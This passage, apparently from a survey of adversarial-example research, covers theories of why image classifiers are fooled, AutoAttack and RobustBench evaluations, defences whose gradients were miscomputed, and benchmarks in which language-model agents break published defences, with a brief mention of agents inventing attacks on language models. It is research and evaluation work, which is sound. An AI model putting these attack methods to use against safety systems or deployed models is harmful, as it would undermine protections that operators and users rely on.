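In a related explanation, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that if images lie near a surface with few dimensions, many directions lead off it. A network can classify points on the surface well but get points just beside it wrong, because it wasn't trained on them. This can't be the whole explanation either, since the attack on the spheres found errors on the data surface itself.

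### Patterns that networks use and people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many adversarial examples come from patterns that help to classify new images, whereas the geometric accounts treat adversarial examples as mistakes.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. If y · f(x) averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the feature helps on clean images, but under attack the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training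 rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that works as well.

To test whether such non-robust features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean images.
2. Give each training image a new target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends all images of one class to the same other class.
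3. Alter the image slightly, so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Store the altered image with the target label as if that were correct.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set contains dogs labelled "frog" and ships labelled "truck". The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
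|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If the rule labels every dog "frog", a network that learns from the visible dog will misclassify clean dogs as frogs. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network can reach 43.7% only by learning patterns from the perturbations that also hold for clean photographs of frogs.

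The team also ran the reverse experiment, building training images meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses. They started from unrelated images and altered each one until it produced the same response in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer as a chosen training image. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and some real robustness. When they used an undefended network to build the images instead, the new classifier had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends on the contents of the training images as well as on the network and the training method.

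This account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar images will find the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those images.

### Features, bugs or both?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several replies with new experiments. One of them, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), examined the random targets and found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. Random labels are unrelated to the visible content of the picture, so even slightly strengthening cat-like features in images labelled "cat" gives a network something to learn from. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author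 Responses*, agreed that this happens but pointed to the fixed rule, under which visible features predict the wrong class. This answers Goh's objection for the 43.7% result but not for the higher figures.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network only on unaltered images with wrong labels, and it too generalised to the original test set. He saw the earlier experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such errors carry information about features. If a mediocre classifier labels a horse "frog" because the background is green, a network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which often leads to correct predictions.

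Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He changed the attack's objective so that the image had to fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, kept giving the right label:

minimise loss(f, x′, target) + average over the ten networks of loss(fᵢ, x′, true label).

He then repeated the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a rule that moves each class to the next one. These are his results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

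| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Clean images given the next class's label instead | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled their own network about as reliably as PGD's did, but they hardly transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. It relied on the visible objects and repeated the wrong labels. So an ordinary network also has weaknesses that other networks don't share. Even when trained on PGD's examples, the new network relied more on visible content than on the perturbations in this test. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it relied more on the perturbations, and its predictions matched the true labels 33.2% of the time and the shifted labels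 27.3% of the time. How much a network relies on hidden patterns rather than visible ones therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every value. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its classification of nearly every test picture.

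Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a bug-free network would still use fragile patterns. The disagreement is therefore about what share of adversarial examples comes from each cause, which none of these experiments measured. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that later studies should distinguish the two kinds.

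It is also unclear what the fragile patterns, or "non-robust features", are. They may be meaningless regularities in a dataset, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Work on privacy has since given indirect support to the idea that networks can classify well from patterns that carry little visible meaning. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct the faces a recognition network was trained on. They reversed adversarial training to push the network away from robust features. An outside network could then identify the person in 6.5% of the reconstructions, compared with 84% before, while the recognition network remained accurate. Across several existing privacy defences,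 vulnerability to adversarial examples and resistance to reconstruction had an almost perfectly linear relationship (R² = 0.95). A stronger reconstruction attack might recover more.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If some useful patterns are fragile, a network that stops using them should lose accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued this in 2018, and Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own mathematical model.

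Suppose an image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 100 weak features, each of which averages 0.2 in the direction of the label, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.4 can shift the weak averages from 0.2 to −0.2, which makes the sum right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so it is still right 90% of the time. A classifier that relies on the strong feature to withstand this attack therefore loses 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

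In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, two classes are clouds of points with the same Gaussian spread. An ordinarily trained classifier measures distance relative to that spread, so a tiny change in pixel values can have a large effect in a direction where the clouds are narrow. An ℓ2 limit restricts changes equally in every direction, so an attacker exploits the narrow ones. For a given total spread, the classifier is least vulnerable when the clouds are equally wide in all directions. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the narrow directions were wider, so it relies on them less.

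These results don't show that robustness and accuracy always trade off. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. Nakkiran's black and white pictures are similar, since ignoring the wrong labels doesn't reduce accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. Robustness and accuracy rise together on the two spheres. Whether a loss of accuracy on photographs is unavoidable depends on how many of their useful patterns are fragile, which can't be determined from these models.

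### More features than dimensions

A third group of explanations concerns how a network represents features internally. "Feature" has a narrower meaning here, such as "contains fur" or "is green", which the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Superposition means that a network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define it in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others:

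reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction.

Suppose 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An ordinary picture activates two of them at a strength of 1, which raises the dog reading by a harmless 0.2. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.4 raises it by 2. As in Goodfellow's linear argument, many small contributions add up, but here they do so across features inside the network as well as across pixels.

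Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training on the same data lowered the number of features per dimension. The main attack took only one gradient step after adding noise, so the measured vulnerability could be too low.

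Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. The more robust the model, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD images activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images and only 128 for one-step adversarial examples.

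This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the toy networks. Activations could become easier to reconstruct because they are simpler, whether or not features overlap. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from a random starting point can score nearly as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

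*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) controlled the overlap between features directly. In its artificial task, a network must pass the evidence for each class through a narrow layer and then identify the class with the most evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's changes pointed close to the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is to be expected, because the network is linear and the calculated direction is therefore the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD follows.

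In their transfer experiment, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Correlated inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. On CIFAR-10, they tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack moved the logits of the uninvolved classes. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional network, so overlap between its class directions explains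 little of its vulnerability. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine this account with the one based on useful patterns. He trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while with ordinary training they kept all 100 at the two highest levels. The result fits both accounts, but the experiment's design made it likely. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the attacker's ℓ2 budget, set at 10% of the average input's length, works out at roughly 1. The attacker could therefore easily overwhelm the weak features, so keeping them was of little use to the network.

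### Observations that could separate the accounts

These explanations differ on why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In a high-dimensional space, even a low error rate puts some mistake near most inputs, but this doesn't explain why two networks would make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are expected if both networks rely on the same patterns in the images. Superposition also predicts shared mistakes, but only between networks that arrange their features alike. Researchers could test this by training networks that use the same patterns but arrange them differently. If transfer disappeared, the arrangement would matter more than the patterns.

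A more direct test would reduce the overlap between features throughout an ordinary network, without changing its training images or its accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, the network should become much more robust. If the network mostly relies on fragile patterns in the images, it should stay vulnerable, because those patterns would still be present and useful. Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing the overlap this way in a real network. Measuring the result would also require an adaptive attack.

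## 2020 to 2026: standard tests of robustness and what they miss

An adaptive attack takes an expert with time to study one defence, and there were never enough such experts. Everyone else needed a test they could run without choosing a step size, a loss or a number of restarts, because those choices could make their defence look stronger than it was. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into such a test, called AutoAttack. They presented it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

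### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD's results depend heavily on its step size, and the loss usually stops rising after a few steps anyway. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, which can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then checks its progress at set points. A run of 100 steps has checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, the attack halves the step size if either of these is true:

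- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the attack has not beaten its best loss since then.

There are 19 steps between the first two checks, for example, so at least 15 of them must raise the loss for the attack to keep its step size. Whenever the attack halves its step size, it also returns to the best image it has found so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and falls to 2/255 after three halvings. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the whole budget, and the later, shorter stretches refine what it finds. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

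Auto-PGD was only modestly stronger than PGD with a fixed step size. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy across 43 models was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did in distilled networks. For example, multiplying the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog" (the correct label), "cat" and "truck" by 1,000 changes no predicted labels, but it lowers the probability of "cat" to about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, which even 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

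Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

With the original logits, this is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.667. With the larger ones it is −2,000/3,000, which is the same number.

| | Logits 3, 1, 0 | Logits 3,000, 1,000, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" | 84.4% | 100% after rounding |
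| Slopes of cross-entropy for the three logits | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The ratio is the same for every image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is also the same. The attack is designed to raise the loss above zero, which happens only when another class scores higher than "dog".

The Carlini-Wagner logit margin also still works after the multiplication, but its value changes from −2 to −2,000, so a large enough scale could in principle cause problems for it too. In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin did up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR loss and never more than five points better.

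AutoAttack uses a targeted version that pushes the image towards one wrong class t:

−(logit of the correct class − logit of t) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits).

The new denominator is needed because t may have the third-highest logit. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1.

This problem persisted in 2020, four years after Carlini and Wagner had explained the failure of defensive distillation. A CIFAR-10 network from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets* had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

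### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order, and each one gets only the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, accepting any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary with a chosen wrong class. Like DeepFool, it treats that boundary as flat. It also tries nine classes.
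4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The first three take 100 steps per run. The model's robust accuracy is the share of images that survive all four.

The attacks fail on different models, as these CIFAR-10 results show. The budget is about 8/255.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
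| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

FAB failed on every image that the k-winners-take-all network had classified correctly. Square Attack was the most effective against that network, though it was the weakest of the four attacks on most CIFAR-10 models. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points behind.

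Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception was a network that scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, against the 52.81% its designers had reported using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

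For defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

Most of the adversarially trained models lost only a few points. Some of the original papers reported results on only part of the test set, so differences of about a point may be due to chance, but the collapses are far too large to explain that way.

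### RobustBench and its rules

AutoAttack, a standard test, made it possible for Croce and colleagues to build RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. Anyone submitting a defence must have a public paper and share the trained model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 paper that proposes a new defence, still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

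RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack has a fair chance of testing properly. There are three restrictions:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, which rules out defences that round pixel values.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image. With a random model, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies, as Defense-GAN does.

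Croce and colleagues admit that the rules for entry may bias the leaderboard, since a defence that uses randomness could be good and still not qualify. They preferred reliable figures for fewer models, and said they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

AutoAttack can give misleading results even for a model that follows all three rules, so the software issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. This check automates one of the warning signs from 2018, a black-box attack beating white-box ones. It was prompted by the k-winners-take-all network in the table above, whose robust accuracy Square Attack lowered by more than 10 points. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced the network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

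The leaderboard therefore has two columns for robust accuracy, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the lowest figure any known attack has achieved.

### MeanSparse: an overestimate on the leaderboard

The second entry in RobustBench's ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 shows why both columns are needed. It uses MeanSparse, an operation that designers add to a network after adversarial training. When one of the network's internal values is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small variations. The resulting model's accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure in that column, but 73.10% under the best known attack.

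That attack is Auto-PGD with backward-pass approximation, the standard workaround for operations with no useful gradient. MeanSparse has no gradient wherever it replaces a value with the average, so this was an obvious attack to try.

The 2.18-point gap is larger than the gain MeanSparse appeared to give. The same network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse, so the gain was about 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but the better attack leaves a loss of 0.6. Another network scored 71.07% without MeanSparse and 72.08% with it under AutoAttack, then 68.94% with it under the better attack. The plain networks might also lose a little to an attack designed for them, so these comparisons aren't exact, but the results no longer provide any evidence that MeanSparse helps.

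The warning flag is not set for either MeanSparse model. Of the 98 defended models in the table, four have a gap of more than one point between the columns. The flag is set for only two of them, k-winners-take-all and a model based on differential equations that fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The flag can detect a useless gradient only if Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, and 5,000 random proposals are often not enough to find them.

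For most of the other models, the two columns are identical or differ by a few hundredths of a point. The leaderboard doesn't show whether this is because AutoAttack's estimates are close to the models' true robustness or because nobody has tried a stronger attack.

### Purification and wrongly computed gradients

The rules exclude some of the defences with the most impressive claims. Nie and colleagues proposed one of these, DiffPure, in 2022. It adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise step by step, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. They reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

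Attacking the whole system requires computing gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a method that saves memory but introduces errors. In 2023, Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a shortened chain of steps, averaged them over the randomness, and measured a robust accuracy of about 47%.

Kassis and colleagues later found more errors of this kind and released DiffBreak, a toolkit for computing the gradients correctly. They also objected to the usual scoring method, which gives the defence one random attempt at purifying each adversarial image. A real attacker can submit the same image again. If purification fails only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 submissions is 88%. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies helped, but a stronger attack defeated that too.

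### A multi-scale ensemble

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which proposed a new defence. It gives the network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. The defence appeared robust without adversarial training. Perturbations made against it also resembled the target class to people, which is usually a sign of real robustness.

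By November, Zhang and colleagues had found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions hid the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Those are the revised figures. The first version of the attack reported even lower ones, but its code let some pixel values change by up to 20 times the budget, as the 2025 note on implementation errors pointed out. The error shows that attack code needs checking as well as defence code. The note is right that the defence keeps some robustness, but it is far less than originally claimed.

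### Dummy classes: a defence that obeys the rules

Dummy-class defences are harder for AutoAttack to test because they work without randomness, an optimisation loop or missing gradients. A network for ten classes gets 20 outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. Training pushes clean images of dogs towards "dog" and adversarial ones towards "dummy dog". In use, the system treats both answers as "dog".

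Suppose a picture of a dog has a logit of 3 for "dog", 2 for "dummy dog" and 1 for "cat". AutoAttack tries to push any other logit above the one for "dog", and "dummy dog" is the closest. It raises "dummy dog" to 3 and lowers "dog" to 2. The attack's loss counts this as a success, but the system still answers "dog" because it treats "dummy dog" as "dog". The attack only fools the system if the logit for "cat" is higher than both.

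Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote a loss that pushes the image away from both outputs at once:

α · loss(x′, "dog") + (1 − α) · loss(x′, "dummy dog"), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·d)).

Here d is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "dummy dog", and c sets how sharply the weight shifts between them. With c = 2, about the best value for one of the defences, α is 0.73 when "dog" leads by 0.5 and 0.27 when the dummy leads by 0.5. The attack pushes harder on whichever label is ahead while still pushing on the other. Raising c to 100, which made the attack work on only one label at a time, weakened it. Yu and colleagues also divide the logits by the gap between the top two, to avoid the rounding errors that severely weaken attacks using cross-entropy.

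They tested dummy classes with three adversarial training methods, at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for the strongest version of their attack, which takes 1,000 steps.

| Training method | Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
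| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

The dummy-class network in the first row had appeared to avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it seems to have gained clean accuracy by losing robustness. It is a ResNet-18 with 29.52% robust accuracy. Several ResNet-18s on RobustBench that don't use dummy classes have 51% to 56% robust accuracy, with lower clean accuracy.

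More computation would not have fixed AutoAttack's evaluation here. It ran for 4,900 steps on the first model, and DAWA overtook it after three. The fault is the same as in asymmetrical adversarial training, where the designers' attack raised a detector score that the system did not use. Yu and colleagues present their result as a basic limitation of today's evaluation methods, which is fair for any test with a fixed loss. But under the 2019 guidelines, defenders were already supposed to design an attack for their own system, and a defender who did so would have had to consider what counts as a wrong answer.

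### Stronger and cheaper test suites

Croce and Hein put AutoAttack's four attacks together by hand, and other researchers have tried to improve on their choice. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to assemble such a set automatically from the same attacks.

It is harder to measure how close an attack comes to the best possible one, so AttackBench, an earlier benchmark of attacks, uses the best known results instead. It runs a pool of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation, and keeps the smallest one found for each image. An attack's optimality index measures how close its perturbations come to these minimum sizes.

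Suppose the smallest known perturbations for four images have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack finds perturbations of sizes 1, 3, 3 and 4. The averages are 2.5 and 2.75. The attack succeeds on all four images by size 4, so the index is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%. An attack that matched the smallest known size on every image would score 100%.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this index to build sets of attacks for a chosen amount of computation. Their method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra run of an attack, improves the index most per query (one forward or backward pass through the model). They chose the sets using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

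With 12,000 queries per image, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The average index rose from 97.1% to 99.6% in ℓ2, but only from 99.2% to 99.6% in ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's score by drawing straight lines between ten budgets, so small differences may not be real.

AutoAttack is therefore already close to the best known attacks on models of this kind in ℓ∞, the norm that most defences use. This supports most of the leaderboard's robustness estimates, but it doesn't support estimates for a defence like dummy classes. The record comes from a fixed pool of attacks, and the index can't reveal a weakness that all of them miss.

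Scionis and colleagues also object to testing at a single budget. One model can be more robust than another at 8/255 and less robust at 4/255, so a ranking depends partly on which ε is chosen. When they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places, but only one pair swapped order above the standard budget, so most of the movement must come from smaller budgets. They propose ranking models by the whole curve of accuracy against ε. This is sensible for comparing defences, but someone who cares about one particular budget still needs the accuracy at that budget.

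### Handing the work to AI agents

An AI agent might be able to adapt to a new defence, which a fixed test can't do. AutoAdvExBench, the 2025 benchmark from Carlini and colleagues, gives a language model the code of a defence and 1,000 images. The model has to alter the images to fool the defence while keeping each change within the budget. Scoring is automatic, because a program can check the size of each change and run the defence on the altered images.

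The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences. To find them, the team narrowed 612,495 preprints down to 211 papers with distinct defences and public code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 46 papers, some with more than one implementation. Another 24 defences come from a self-study course and are versions of published defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

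General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages, as a human attacker would. It gets the defence's code running, makes it possible to compute gradients through the defence, tries an attack with a single gradient step, and extends this to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It failed most often at the first stage, where it couldn't get the code for 20 defences to run. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

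Some of the other failures resembled those described in the 2018 audit. In one case the agent wrapped a troublesome operation in code that supplied a made-up gradient, which was not zero but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix them.

The preprint of March 2025 and the version published at a conference that July give different results, because the later one includes newer models.

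| Version | Attacker | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| July 2025 | Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. Models with similar scores on simplified defences can therefore differ greatly in their ability to break real ones.

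A defence counts as "broken" here if its accuracy falls below half its clean value, and no attacker should expect to break every defence by that standard. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 87.14% clean accuracy, so an attack would have to push it below 43.57%, and AutoAttack leaves it at 44.04%. A quick attack that halves a defence's accuracy is also less thorough than a careful re-evaluation, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their results as final verdicts on individual defences.

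All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The newest model in the public table of runs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to a library of earlier attacks on language models devised new ones that beat more than 30 existing methods, though they did much worse without the library. The agents were attacking text models and had working code to start from, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that the 37% is very dated.

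### Harder problems ahead

Several of the people behind AutoAdvExBench also worked on a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues). It argues that a decade of work on small image perturbations produced slow progress on a toy problem. Researchers have since moved on to large language models, where the paper argues that problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and even harder to evaluate. It warns that another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

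The part about evaluation is the most convincing. With an image classifier, researchers can check whether an altered picture is within the perturbation budget, ε, and whether the label is wrong, yet they still misjudged the robustness of dozens of defences. Attacks on chatbots have no agreed equivalent of ε, and somebody has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Agents may well make attacks take less work in both settings, but an agent can only improve an attack reliably if it can tell when the attack has worked.

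## 2018 to 2026: the defences that held and the robustness they give

In the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues, only adversarial training kept its reported accuracy, and the most robust image classifiers still rely on it. Certification, which proves robustness instead of testing it with attacks, has also held up, but its guarantees for photographs cover much smaller changes than researchers usually test.

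### Training against PGD

In the first version of adversarial training, networks saw one-step adversarial examples and learned to resist only the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and wrote the goal as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over the weights θ: average over training images of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where no entry of δ may exceed ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, each update of the weights works like this:

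1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image with seven PGD steps of 2/255, from a random starting point.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights to lower that loss. The next time the same image comes up, attack it afresh.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds, because ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

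PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so even a very low loss does not prove that the trained network resists every allowed perturbation. Training is also slow, because each update takes seven extra forward and backward passes through the network. The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they learned well from clean images.

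Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". The version on RobustBench classifies 44.04% correctly under AutoAttack. Years of stronger attacks have therefore lowered the original figure by less than two points, while the accuracy of many other defences from the same period fell to almost nothing.

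### TRADES: setting the price of robustness

A network can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the clean image wrong already, or it may get the clean image right but have a decision boundary within reach of the attacker. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES around this split. Its loss for each image is

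loss(f(x), y) + β · maximum over x′ of loss(f(x), f(x′)),

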